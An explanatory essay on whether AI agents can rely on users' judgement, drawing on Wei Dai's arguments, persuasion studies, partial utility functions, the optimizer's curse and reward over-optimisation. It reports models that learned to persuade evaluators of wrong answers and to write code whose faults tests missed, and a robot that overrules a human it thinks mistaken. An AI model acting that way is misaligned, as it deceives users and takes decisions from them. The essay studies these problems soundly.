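Unlike a false belief, an inner conflict can occur without any single judgement being wrong. An agent could in principle discover what each part of the user wants and how the user currently combines those wants, since both are psychological facts. To correct the result, the agent would also have to know how the wants should be combined, which the user's present behaviour doesn't establish.

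### Cases with no verdict

Sometimes a case is so unfamiliar that a person has no judgement to report. Dai gave an example in a forum discussion. Suppose you find one day that creatures that seem to be sentient have evolved by accident inside a computer game you are playing. He asked:

- May you shut the game down?
- Does it help if you save it first, and does it still help if you never plan to resume it?
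- What if you can't save it but could recreate the same creatures later from a random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices)?
- What if many other copies of the game are running elsewhere in the galaxy?
- If two copies with identical creatures are running on one computer, may you shut down one of them?

Most people have views about killing animals and about closing computer games, but they can't answer these questions from either. Leaving the game running whenever in doubt isn't safe either. Dai pointed out that if shutting it down would have been fine, keeping it going could waste resources that might have created more value elsewhere.

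One reader tried to answer with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, perspectives and ideas. By that principle, shutting down a saved game is acceptable as long as someone might resume it. Dai replied with a case in which two isolated computers each contain one creature, and one creature can blow up the other's computer for a small reward. Dai read the principle as an objection to depriving others of unique knowledge. The first creature never had access to the other's knowledge, so under this principle it could blow up the other's computer. Dai thought the creatures' experiences should count too, but he remained very unsure of the answers to his own questions.

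He later suggested that we sometimes can't reach a verdict because our values may apply to our mental models of a situation and not directly to the physical world. If a situation is too alien for us to model, we can't evaluate it. In some cases, then, a better description might be enough for us to reach a verdict.

An agent facing such a case first has to recognise that its user has no verdict, which is difficult if the user answers anyway. It then has to know how the user would extend existing views to the new case. The reader and Dai did this by proposing a principle and testing it against examples, but they did not agree on an answer. Even a perfect record of a person's past judgements might not contain an answer.

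### Persuasive wrong arguments

A wrong argument can also persuade a user who had no view, or change the mind of one who was right. Wen and colleagues tested this too, giving 35 people, who mostly described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, a long passage and a question about it with two possible answers. A language model chose an answer and argued for it, and the evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In one case the model used made-up statistics to defend a wrong answer about funding for open-access journals. An evaluator agreed, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

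In one version of the experiment, the model trained against a reward model that imitated careful human judgements of such arguments. Evaluators accepted 41.0 per cent of its wrong answers before this training and 65.1 per cent afterwards. Their overall error rate reached 58.5 per cent, which is worse than chance.

That comparison is between two versions of a model, so it doesn't show how people would have done without any argument. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) includes a group who took a quiz without a persuader. When human persuaders argued for wrong answers, quiz takers' accuracy was 62.4 per cent, 7.8 percentage points below that group's. It was lower still when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The model also raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when it argued for right answers.

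Explanations meant to help can have a similar effect. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people check answers that an AI system had extracted from three science articles. About 30 per cent of the answers were deliberately wrong. Some people had the full article, some had three relevant passages, and some had an explanation written by a language model. Those with the full article accepted 71.5 per cent of the answers, close to the 70 per cent that were correct. Those with the explanation accepted 86.5 per cent. Combined with the study's accuracy figures, this implies that they accepted roughly six in ten of the wrong answers, compared with about a quarter for people with the full article. The participants had little at stake, and professionals might be more careful.

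Even a list of suggestions can displace a person's own judgement. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether an AI system was lying or planning something dangerous. Unaided groups of three people answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and an AI model answered 65.3 per cent correctly. On the questions that the model got wrong, the unaided groups were right 36.7 per cent of the time, while groups who saw up to three candidate answers from the model, each with a short reason, were right 20.6 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the drop. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also found that candidate answers helped people when the AI was right and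 gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong.

Help worked better when Jain and colleagues gave raters only search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. On sentences that the AI had judged correctly, these raters were 79.3 per cent accurate, against 71.3 per cent for unaided raters. On sentences that it had judged wrongly, they did no worse than unaided raters.

To correct for persuasion, an agent has to know whether an argument is sound, which is separate from whether the user accepts it. If the agent chooses the arguments, it also has to know which ones persuade for reasons unrelated to their soundness.

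### How narrow is the reliable region?

Nobody in these experiments had to judge anything as strange as the game with the creatures. Dai and Rohin Shah, then an alignment researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed about how far human judgement can be trusted in such cases.

Dai once thought that people probably have something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning led him to think instead that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, surrounded by a lot of bad behaviour. Issawiki quotes him comparing a human to "a really badly designed AI", full of security holes and confused about its own values.

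Shah thought the comparison was weaker than it seems. He expected people's quick, intuitive value judgements to be horribly wrong outside current environments, but people can also reason explicitly and know something about the limits of their own knowledge, which should help them notice when a case is odd.

Dai agreed that explicit reasoning might eventually reach the right judgements, given enough time and discussion with friendly people, though perhaps only for the few who are especially good at it. In the shorter run it is often wrong, and he thought it is probably also vulnerable to extremely persuasive but mistaken arguments. He accepted that intuition and reasoning check each other, because people feel confused when the two disagree. Another commenter had given the example of someone whose grand theory of society implies killing a class of people, where a gut feeling that this is wrong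 is a useful safeguard.

But the two can fail together, for instance when a person badly wants a conclusion to be true, or one can be so confident that it overrides the other. Dai gave Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible examples of people exploiting such failures in others. He expected the safeguard to work less well against a more powerful optimiser. He added that when people do feel confused about their values, the safe choice is unclear.

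Shah agreed on balance, with the reservation that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments far from the one in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers can fail on pictures very close to those they trained on. This is a good reason to doubt that the region where human judgement is reliable is small, but it is weaker for questions of value, because much of that success came with feedback. Engineers can learn that a bridge is badly designed when it falls down, but someone who reaches the wrong conclusion about the creatures in the game gets no comparable feedback.

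The experiments count against relying on people to notice when their judgement is failing. In Irons and colleagues' study, people who received explanations missed many more errors than those with the full article, yet the two groups were about equally confident (4.2 and 4.1 on a five-point scale). The programming students' results give Shah's view some support, since the students were usually less than fully confident when they approved a faulty program. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because the students knew the problems were hard.

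Where a user's judgement fails can also change. When Jain and colleagues retested the same pool of raters after more practice, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. In the reading experiment, people with no time limit provided the correct answers, so the questions that evaluators got wrong in three minutes were within human ability.

The experiments can't measure the share of all possible situations that people judge well. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which both people and models make mistakes, so their figure of 62.5 per cent is weak evidence about everyday judgement. The studies also count errors against a reference answer, which Dai's hardest cases don't have. Jain and colleagues hold that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences, which would mean that no experiment could find people wrong about them.

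Dai's argument may hold even if the region is larger than he thinks. An agent that gains from the user's approval has a reason to exploit the user's blind spots, as the coding model did when it learned to write programs whose faults the students' tests missed. Even rare blind spots could therefore do more harm than they would if the agent came across them only by chance.

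## Partial utility functions and what happens when an agent maximises one

Dai's second premise is that a capable agent optimising by its user's judgement will often end up in situations where that judgement is unreliable. Human judgement is too complicated for anyone to calculate how often this would happen, but the judgement of Dai's machine user is simple enough. The calculation requires an exact definition of a partial utility function, which Dai didn't give.

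### A formal definition

Let X be the set of possible outcomes, and let D, the user's reliable region, be a subset of X. A partial utility function u gives a meaningful number to every outcome in D and to nothing else. The agent sees the user's answers, r, but not u. Inside D, r(x) = u(x). Outside D, r(x) is either "I don't know" or an arbitrary number.

Suppose a user has only ever drunk coffee, tea and water, and values them at 5, 3 and 1. D is the set of those three drinks. Asked about ten drinks she has never tried, she says "I don't know" to six and invents numbers for the other four. The agent now has seven numbers and can't tell from the numbers alone which three reflect her preferences.

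A completion is a full utility function that agrees with u everywhere in D. If even one outcome lies outside D, there are infinitely many completions, because that outcome could have any value. A user who never says "I don't know" supplies one of them, since r then gives every outcome a number. An agent that maximises r has therefore settled on one completion out of infinitely many, and the user's reliable judgements give it no reason to prefer that one. (This assumes that the numbers outside D are not themselves the user's real values, which some people would dispute.)

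The gaps in u also affect actions that rarely lead outside D, because calculating an action's expected utility requires a number for every possible outcome. If an action has a 99 per cent chance of producing coffee and a 1 per cent chance of producing something outside D, its expected utility is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × an unknown number. If the agent knows that every outcome is worth between −100 and 100, the total lies between 3.95 and 5.95. Without such limits, the total could be any number, even if the chance of leaving D were one in a million. Almost every real action has some small chance of an unfamiliar result, so an agent can't avoid the problem by considering only actions whose expected utility is well defined.

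### Uncertainty, indifference and incomplete preferences

A gap in the user's utility function differs from the agent's uncertainty about a complete one, because more evidence can reduce only the uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives an example in which a robot learns a person's hidden utility function from comparisons between pairs of options. The robot's estimate is vague after 8 comparisons and much tighter after 30. If the agent asked Dai's machine user more questions outside D, it would only learn the arbitrary numbers more exactly.

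Indifference means that two options have the same value. A user who likes coffee and tea equally has a complete function, and any small advantage settles the choice. For example, she takes the coffee if it comes with a biscuit.

A user's preferences are incomplete when the user prefers neither of two options but doesn't consider them equal. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. If the student were indifferent, a small improvement to one option would make him prefer it. But he would probably still be torn if he learned that he could contribute slightly more to the fight. Philosophers use this small-improvement test to tell incomplete preferences from indifference.

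Several utility functions together can represent incomplete preferences. In another example from Benavoli and colleagues, a person has two functions and prefers one option to another only if it scores higher on both. An option that scores 9.47 and 3.05 beats one that scores 7.25 and 1.79. An option that scores 9.10 and 8.88 is neither better nor worse than the one that scores 9.47 and 3.05.

An agent could treat completions in the same way and rank x above y only if x has higher utility under every completion. It would then recover the user's ranking inside D and would not rank any pair that includes an outcome outside D. But the student's two concerns are both his own, whereas most completions have nothing to do with the user. The student can also rank each option against a slightly better version of it, which a user may be unable to do outside D. And the student knows he is torn, while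 Dai's user often gives a number as if nothing were wrong.

Benavoli and colleagues describe another case, in which a person can't tell two options apart because their values are so close. This person has a complete utility function but perceives it imprecisely. When forced to choose, they sometimes pick the worse option, but they lose little by doing so.

### How more options make the result worse

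Suppose the best familiar option has a score and a true value of 0.99. The agent also finds some unfamiliar options, all outside D. The user gives each a random score from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on 0 with about two thirds of its scores between −1 and 1. These scores are unrelated to the options' true values, which average −1. (Measuring the harm requires true values outside D, although Dai doesn't say that his machine user has any.) The agent chooses the option with the highest score.

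A single unfamiliar option has an 83.9 per cent chance of scoring below 0.99. The chance that all n unfamiliar options score below 0.99 is 0.839ⁿ. Otherwise, the agent chooses an unfamiliar option.

| Unfamiliar options | Chance that one of them wins | Average score of the chosen option | Average true value of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.07 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 83% | 1.58 | −0.66 |
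| 100 | nearly 100% | 2.51 | −1.00 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 3.85 | −1.00 |

Without any unfamiliar options, the agent would have delivered 0.99 every time. Adding four brings its average result just below zero. As the agent searches more options, the score of the one it chooses keeps rising, so an agent that monitors only scores will conclude that it is serving its user better.

The example doesn't depend much on how widely the random scores vary. If they varied only a quarter as much, a single unfamiliar option would almost never win. But with 10,000 unfamiliar options, the chance that one of them wins would be about 31 per cent, and with 100,000, about 98 per cent.

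It depends much more on the assumption that unfamiliar options are worse on average. If they were as good on average as the best familiar one, choosing among them at random would do no harm on average. People have spent a long time arranging their surroundings to suit themselves, which gives some reason to expect most large, random changes to a person's life to be for the worse. The assumption is much less plausible for an unfamiliar drink than for an unfamiliar kind of society.

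This supports Dai's premise for agents that search widely, provided some of the user's answers outside D are random numbers high enough to compete with the good ones.

### The optimizer's curse

A milder form of this problem arises even when every estimate is informative and unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered an analyst who estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option will still be worth less than its estimate, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its estimate is too high.

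If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 times the errors' standard deviation. This rises to 1.03 times with four options and 1.54 times with ten.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average disappointment can never be negative. The option the analyst chooses has an estimate at least as high as that of the option that is really best, or the analyst wouldn't have chosen it, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's does. That excess averages zero for the best option, so it averages zero or more for the chosen one.

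The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. If three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler originally gave the latter figure as 0.22 and corrected it in 2007. Errors that affect every option alike also do less damage. If the woman with the savings overrates every fund by the same amount, she still picks the right one.

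In these cases the analyst's estimates still contain information, so choosing the option with the highest estimate is reasonable even though the result is worth less than estimated. But the scores that Dai's machine user gives outside D contain no information, so an agent that maximises them chooses an option that is not only worth less than its score but also worse than the one it would have chosen from a shorter list.

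Smith and Winkler propose that analysts combine each estimate with what they expected before the analysis, and give the estimate less weight the less reliable it is. In the example with 10,000 unfamiliar options, the agent expected a value of −1 and the highest score was 3.85. If the scores deserve no weight, the corrected value is −1 and the agent keeps the familiar option. If they deserved half the weight, the corrected value would be about 1.4 and the agent would choose the unfamiliar option.

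If the agent starts by expecting the same value from every option and trusts every score equally, the correction lowers the value it expects from the top-scoring option but leaves the ranking unchanged. Its choice in the example changes only if it trusts the scores inside D more than those outside it. It therefore has to know roughly where D ends, and someone has to supply the probabilities, as Ben-Haim points out about the method in general. But the agent doesn't need to know why the user's judgement fails outside D.

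### When the user answers "I don't know"

An honest "I don't know" tells the agent that an option is outside D, but not what to do with it. There are at least four ways to treat such an option:

| Treatment | Value the agent gives the option | When the agent chooses it over a familiar option worth 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Score it zero | 0 | Never |
| Average over completions | The average of its possible values, weighted by probability | When the average is above 0.99 |
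| Assume the worst completion | The lowest value the agent considers possible | When even that is above 0.99 |
| Rule it out without asking | None | Only after the user has been able to judge it |

An agent that scores unknown options at zero can be careful or reckless, depending on where somebody happened to put the zero in its utility function. Subtracting 2 from every number in the function leaves all its rankings unchanged, but the best familiar option then scores −1.01, so the agent would choose any unknown option over it.

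Averaging over completions avoids this problem. If the agent correctly expects unfamiliar options to be worth −1 on average, and can't tell them apart, it chooses the familiar one. But the user's function doesn't supply the probabilities, so the agent or its designer has to get them from somewhere else. An optimistic designer who expected unfamiliar options to be worth 1.2 on average would make an agent that always preferred them.

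An agent that assumes the worst about outcomes outside D needs a lowest possible value. Suppose a plan has a 99 per cent chance of an outcome worth 1.5 and a 1 per cent chance of something outside D. If nothing can be worse than −10, the plan is worth at least 1.385, and the agent chooses it over the familiar option. If the lowest possible value is −100, the plan may be worth only 0.485, and the agent rejects it. With no lowest value, the agent has to reject every plan that might lead outside D, which may be all of its plans.

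Ruling an option out until the user can judge it is stricter than penalising it heavily, because a big enough gain can outweigh any fixed penalty. Benavoli and colleagues similarly argue that an instruction to shut down needs absolute priority over an agent's tasks, because if the agent has many tasks, the total value of finishing them can exceed any fixed reward for obeying.

This caution can mean missing a large gain. Suppose the user has answered "I don't know" to 100 options, of which 5 are worth 18 each and 95 are worth −2 each. They still average −1, so an agent that can't tell them apart is right to choose the familiar option under any of the four treatments, as long as an agent that averages has the right probabilities. But it gives up the chance of gaining about 17.

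If the agent could investigate options one at a time, it would find a good one after about 17 attempts on average. The search would therefore be worthwhile if each attempt reduced utility by less than about 1. An agent that averages over completions can calculate this. An agent that assumes the worst never starts, because it expects to lose utility by searching and find nothing. An agent that scores unknown options at zero doesn't start either, because it treats zero as their true value.

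None of these treatments helps with unfamiliar options that receive a number. If half of the 100 options get "I don't know" and the other half get random scores, an unfamiliar option still wins more than 99.9 per cent of the time. To prevent this, the agent has to apply its caution to everything outside D, whether or not the user gave an answer.

It also has to be very good at recognising what is outside D. Suppose it searches 10,000 unfamiliar options and identifies 99.9 per cent of them as unfamiliar. About ten slip through, and the chance that one of them beats the familiar option is still about 80 per cent. To bring that chance below 1 per cent, the agent could miss at most about six unfamiliar options in a million. A rough idea of where the user's judgement fails may be enough for an agent that compares a few options, but an agent that searches thousands needs a far more accurate one.

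### Rewards that leave something out

So far the agent has left D because random scores happened to be high. It can also leave D systematically, even if every number it uses is accurate for what it measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* for a person who cares about several features of the world but gives a robot a reward that covers only some of them.

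Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the designer's utility is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each feature is 5. If the system's reward counts only revenue and engagement quality, and no feature can fall below zero, the system raises those two to about 7.1 each and lets the others fall to zero, which leaves the designer with a utility of about 14.1.

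The general result concerns a robot that keeps improving its reward as far as the world allows. The person's utility increases with every feature, and so does the use of some limited resource. The theorem has two conditions:

- For any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
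- At least one feature missing from the reward can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, optimising a fixed reward that omits a feature eventually pushes the person's utility below any chosen level, provided the omitted feature can fall far enough. How far it must be able to fall depends on the level chosen.

For any level of utility, consider the state with the highest reward among those at least that good. From there, the robot can slightly lower a feature that the reward omits, without losing any reward, and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the reward counts. This increases the reward, but every state with a higher reward is below the chosen level of utility, so a robot that keeps optimising has to drop below that level.

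Without the compactness condition, maximising a partial utility function need not lower the person's utility. If utility is the sum of two features and the sum can't exceed 10, a robot can endlessly raise one feature at the other's expense while the person's utility stays at 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds in a large class of cases where each further increase in a feature brings less benefit relative to the resources it uses. Even then, the theorem is about where optimisation eventually leads, and in the content example the designer benefits at first.

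The reward in this model can also serve as a partial utility function if we take it to measure how good the world would be with the missing features at their starting values. The paper shows that the reward is then exactly right as long as those features don't change. The states where they don't change form a reliable region, which the robot leaves because doing so frees resources. This supports Dai's second premise more strongly than the example with random scores does, because the user here makes no random errors.

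But the person in the model has a true utility function that covers every state, which Dai's machine user may not have.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting the person change the reward at regular intervals. If the robot might act in the most harmful way possible between changes, the person's best choice is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. If the robot lowers a feature the reward omits only when doing so raises one the reward includes, then a reward based on what the person currently cares about most makes small changes reliably beneficial. The person can then set a new reward and repeat the process. This works because the person in the model always knows what matters most in the current state.

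### Over-optimised reward models

Language models show similar results. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people to avoid the cost of human labels. They trained other reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against these imitations, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score, much as the agent in the worked example does. With both methods, the gold-standard score eventually fell as optimisation continued.

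For reinforcement learning, a simple formula describes the rise and fall:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in the gold-standard score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it started. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. If α is 2 and β is 1, for example, the gain peaks when d is about 2.7 and falls back to zero when d is about 7.4.

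Over-optimisation still occurred without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, and used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The same formula fitted the results well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

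More recent work asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In a mathematical model by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, an agent learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers. The true values of the answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. If K is the KL divergence, the average gain is at most

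σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The data limit the agent's gain because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. The agent knows nothing about the other answers, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The most it can do is find the best relevant answer among those compared. As in the worked example, the highest of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40 per cent.

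Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should be about log(pM). With less optimisation the agent misses improvements, and with more it risks over-optimising. They tested the law by training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The predicted growth with the amount of data fitted better than a linear or square-root relationship.

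They also describe a related 2026 model by Marklund and colleagues, in which an agent that optimises its objective over a large set of outcomes is very likely to do catastrophically badly. In their own model, answers outside the data are as good on average as any others, so choosing one wastes effort but does no harm. Their model therefore explains a plateau better than a collapse. In the worked example, a wider search did so much damage because unfamiliar options were worse on average.

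The new law gives some support for rejecting the strong conclusion. A designer can use it to estimate when an agent should stop optimising from the amount of data, without any theory of the user's errors. But in all these experiments the gold standard is correct by definition. If it were a user like Dai's, whose verdicts outside D are arbitrary, more comparisons there would only allow the agent to optimise harder for those verdicts.

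### Why assistance may require incomplete preferences

An agent can also go wrong by treating a gap in the user's ranking as an error. Benavoli and colleagues show how this can happen in an assistance game where a robot has a new idea that might help a human. The robot can carry out the idea, leave things as they are, or let the human decide.

Suppose the robot thinks the idea is equally likely to make the human better off by 4 or worse off by 2. Going ahead gains 1 on average, and doing nothing gains 0. Deferring gains 2 on average if the human always accepts the idea when it is good and rejects it when it is bad. But if the robot is certain that the idea is worth 4 and believes that the human wrongly rejects good ideas a tenth of the time, deferring gains only 3.6 on average, so the robot does better by going ahead. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that is certain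 of the human's utility never does best by deferring to a human who makes mistakes.

Suppose a woman wants to live near her work and near her family, and can't rank two flats, one close to each. Each time she is forced to choose, she weighs the two concerns slightly differently, so she picks one flat on Monday and the other on Thursday. A robot that assumes she has a single complete utility function will wrongly treat the inconsistency as a mistake. If it is also certain of its estimate of that function, it will choose a flat for her.

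Benavoli and colleagues therefore argue that people should be able to answer that two options are incomparable, and that the robot should learn several utility functions instead of one. In their model, acting alone is then never better than deferring to a rational human on all the things she cares about. They call the usual way of collecting preferences for language models, which makes people choose one of two answers, "flawed from the start".

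The woman's robot has a model of her errors, and that model leads it to overrule her. If an agent needs such a model, as the strong conclusion holds, the model must also distinguish inconsistent answers that are errors from those that aren't.

The argument for incomplete preferences is weaker when the robot is uncertain, because it may still defer to someone who appears to make mistakes, depending on how uncertain it is and how often the person seems to be wrong. The model also assumes that each of the human's utility functions covers every option, so it shows how to treat a user torn between two real concerns, but not how to treat one who has no view.

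Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't even identify choices like the woman's. Many combine several objectives into one score by giving each a weight, so one option always scores highest unless there is an exact tie. Others list every option that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another. But such a list can include equal options, incomparable options, and options nobody would hesitate between. Wang's example of the last kind is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Wang also thinks an agent that could identify a hard choice would still struggle to resolve it the way people do, by deliberating and coming to care more about one thing than another.

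This is a good objection to agents that only calculate weights or lists, but an agent that can question its user can test whether she is indifferent. If she can't choose between the two flats, it can ask again with the rent of one slightly lower. If she still can't choose, she isn't indifferent between them.

Small changes can also expose random answers. If the agent slightly improves an unfamiliar option and asks again, a user who answers at random will score the better version lower about half the time. The test fails when the user's answers are consistently wrong. The woman with the savings would have passed it, because she would have scored an even smoother fund higher.

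## Whether a person's own values can be mistaken

In the worked example with random scores, each unfamiliar option had a true value that the user's score didn't match. Dai's third premise seems to need something like those true values, because if a user's arbitrary judgements can't be wrong, an agent that follows them is serving its user. The woman with the savings was wrong about the fund, but a person who wants something for its own sake may have nothing to be wrong about.

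### Values as the ground truth

Dai wrote that human values probably have adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a learned system fail badly and that an optimiser can search for. A commenter objected that if an image classifier labels a doctored photograph of a cat as a dog, people can see the mistake by looking at the photograph, and asked what could show a mistake in someone's values. In alignment, those values seem to be the ground truth against which researchers check everything else. They might conflict with an objective morality, if there is one, but then designers should probably align AI with that morality instead.

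Dai answered that it didn't seem right to maximise someone's random responses outside the reliable region as if they were the person's real values. The commenter initially found this appealing but later doubted it.

One reason was that every basic value seems arbitrary. If someone values exercise only because it is healthy, then health is the real value, and without a further reason to value health, it has no more support than a random value. The commenter also expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, not to rank them at random. An argument might change that, but probably by changing beliefs about the situations. Similarly, choosing between investing in education and investing in healthcare is hard mainly because the results are hard to predict. Even a random ranking would be right according to the values that produced it, and the commenter saw no other way to judge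 it.

Missing knowledge explains much of what looks like bad values, but more knowledge doesn't always help. In Dai's example of sentient creatures in a computer game, a player could know every line of the program and still not know whether shutting down one of two identical copies does any harm. People aren't quite indifferent in such cases either. Most would want an agent to find out more before choosing between two alien societies, rather than pick whichever came with a free biscuit. The commenter agreed that waiting could be prudent, but counted this as another problem of knowledge.

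Dai had no definitive answer, but he thought some values are more arbitrary than others. Values about familiar situations that a person learned as a child, or values with deep philosophical support, seem less arbitrary than values caused by cosmic rays hitting the person's brain. He thought values that come from random extrapolation are more like the ones caused by cosmic rays.

He conceded more about indifference, which led him to suggest that our values apply to mental models. He added that model-building can also go wrong even when it doesn't stop. Many ineffective charities, for instance, might work as adversarial examples against the part of the brain that judges how much we are helping others. But a donor to such a charity is wrong about the facts, and the commenter had already allowed for that kind of error.

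Dai proposed using philosophical reasoning to judge a random ranking. Such reasoning might reveal the right way to extend the sounder parts of a person's values to new cases, or show whether an objective morality exists and what it implies in those cases.

The comparison with cosmic rays is persuasive, but a strange origin alone can't discredit a value. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) imagines that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia and then learn that a pill gave you the belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a justification for it. Some philosophers argue in the same way that natural selection shaped our values without tracking moral truth. The most ambitious version of this argument implies that all our values are hopelessly mistaken, which would discredit the familiar values that Dai wants to build on as well as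 the unfamiliar ones. Dale and Saad call these arguments extremely controversial. They also note that such an argument would fail against the rules of etiquette, because people's attitudes determine those rules.

If a person's good resembles etiquette in this respect, Dai needs a sense of "arbitrary" that doesn't depend on moral truth. A value might be more arbitrary the less it connects with the person's other values. A man who learned that a cosmic ray had made him want a green house could drop the wish and stay much the same. If he learned that evolution had made him love his children, he couldn't stop loving them without becoming a different person. Some of his values are therefore more arbitrary than others, but an agent still wouldn't know how to extend the less arbitrary ones to new cases.

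### Errors that nobody can detect

Another commenter argued to Dai that if our values go wrong in situations we can never detect, the problem is hopeless, because solving it would require identifying those situations. If we can identify them, as people can with addiction to social media, then in the commenter's view only some of our values go wrong, our true and complete values never do, and an AI that models us accurately will be just as immune.

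The dilemma leaves out errors that a person can't detect yet, or that only someone else can detect. If an author finds a spelling mistake the day after posting a letter, the mistake was already there when she posted it. The woman with the savings recognised her error only after she lost the money, though an accountant might have pointed it out earlier. If an agent acts on what its user thinks now, anything the user could work out later comes too late to prevent the action, and some actions are irreversible.

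Even if a person's true values never misbehave, they can differ from what the person judges today if they are defined as the values that remain after the person has identified every failure. That difference is enough for Dai's weak conclusion. Unless the AI waits for the person to find the failures, it can share the true values' immunity to failure only by using a model of the user to predict which judgements the person would reject.

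Even when an agent can't detect its user's errors, it may be able to avoid them by staying in familiar situations, just as a captain in fog can avoid rocks she can't see by staying in waters she has sailed before. The agent doesn't need to know which unfamiliar situations the user would misjudge. An error that nobody could ever detect is an error only if there are truths about value that no amount of thought would reveal.

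But later judgements aren't automatically better. Someone addicted to heroin may look back on the years without it as wasted. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commenting on a LessWrong post co-written by the user crazy88, similarly said that a version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, but that he didn't want an AI to count this as a reason to give him any. A later judgement can therefore reveal an earlier error only if the person makes it in good conditions, and someone has to specify which conditions are good.

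### Advice from an ideal self

In many philosophers' theories, what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she were in a better position to judge. Loeb (1995) traces these theories to the intuitions that a person's good must be connected with what motivates her and that her motives are better when she has the facts.

Crazy88 and a co-author illustrate this with someone who wants to drink from a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water. She wouldn't want to if she knew what was in it. But a person who wants to see a film should look up the times, while a fully informed version of her would already know them and wouldn't want to look. Several philosophers therefore ask what the ideal version would advise the actual person to do.

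Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what they would now want if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to them. John Harsanyi added that the person must reason as carefully as possible and be in the right state of mind. Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton and Michael Smith asked what an ideal version of the person would want for the actual one. In Railton's theory, this ideal version has full and vivid information and makes no errors of reasoning.

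These theories offer an answer to the claim that a person's values are the ground truth. The standard still comes only from the person, but it is what she would want in good conditions, so what she wants today can be mistaken.

The theories have problems of their own. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. Crazy88 and the co-author summarise four of his objections:

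- A person's outlook changes over time, so there are many ideal versions of her. The one based on her at 20 may disagree with the one based on her at 60, and it seems arbitrary to favour either.
- People can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life may prevent a person from experiencing another without bias. The ideal self would have to live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. By then its outlook might be too different from the outlook it had during any one life to judge that life well.
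- The whole process might drive the ideal self insane.
- After experiencing perfection, the ideal self might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati's criticism applies more directly to an agent that acts for someone. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) describes the appeal of a bird's-eye view of all the lives we might lead but, according to a review by Norlin (1995), also argues that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about. Murphy (1999) discusses her worry that an ideal self's desires would have no authority over the real person. If an agent sold a woman's house because her ideal self would have approved, she could reasonably ask why that approval should matter to her.

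Murphy also quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations these theories remove help shape how we value things. For example, a self with unlimited time might not understand why a parent would give up a promotion to spend more time with their child.

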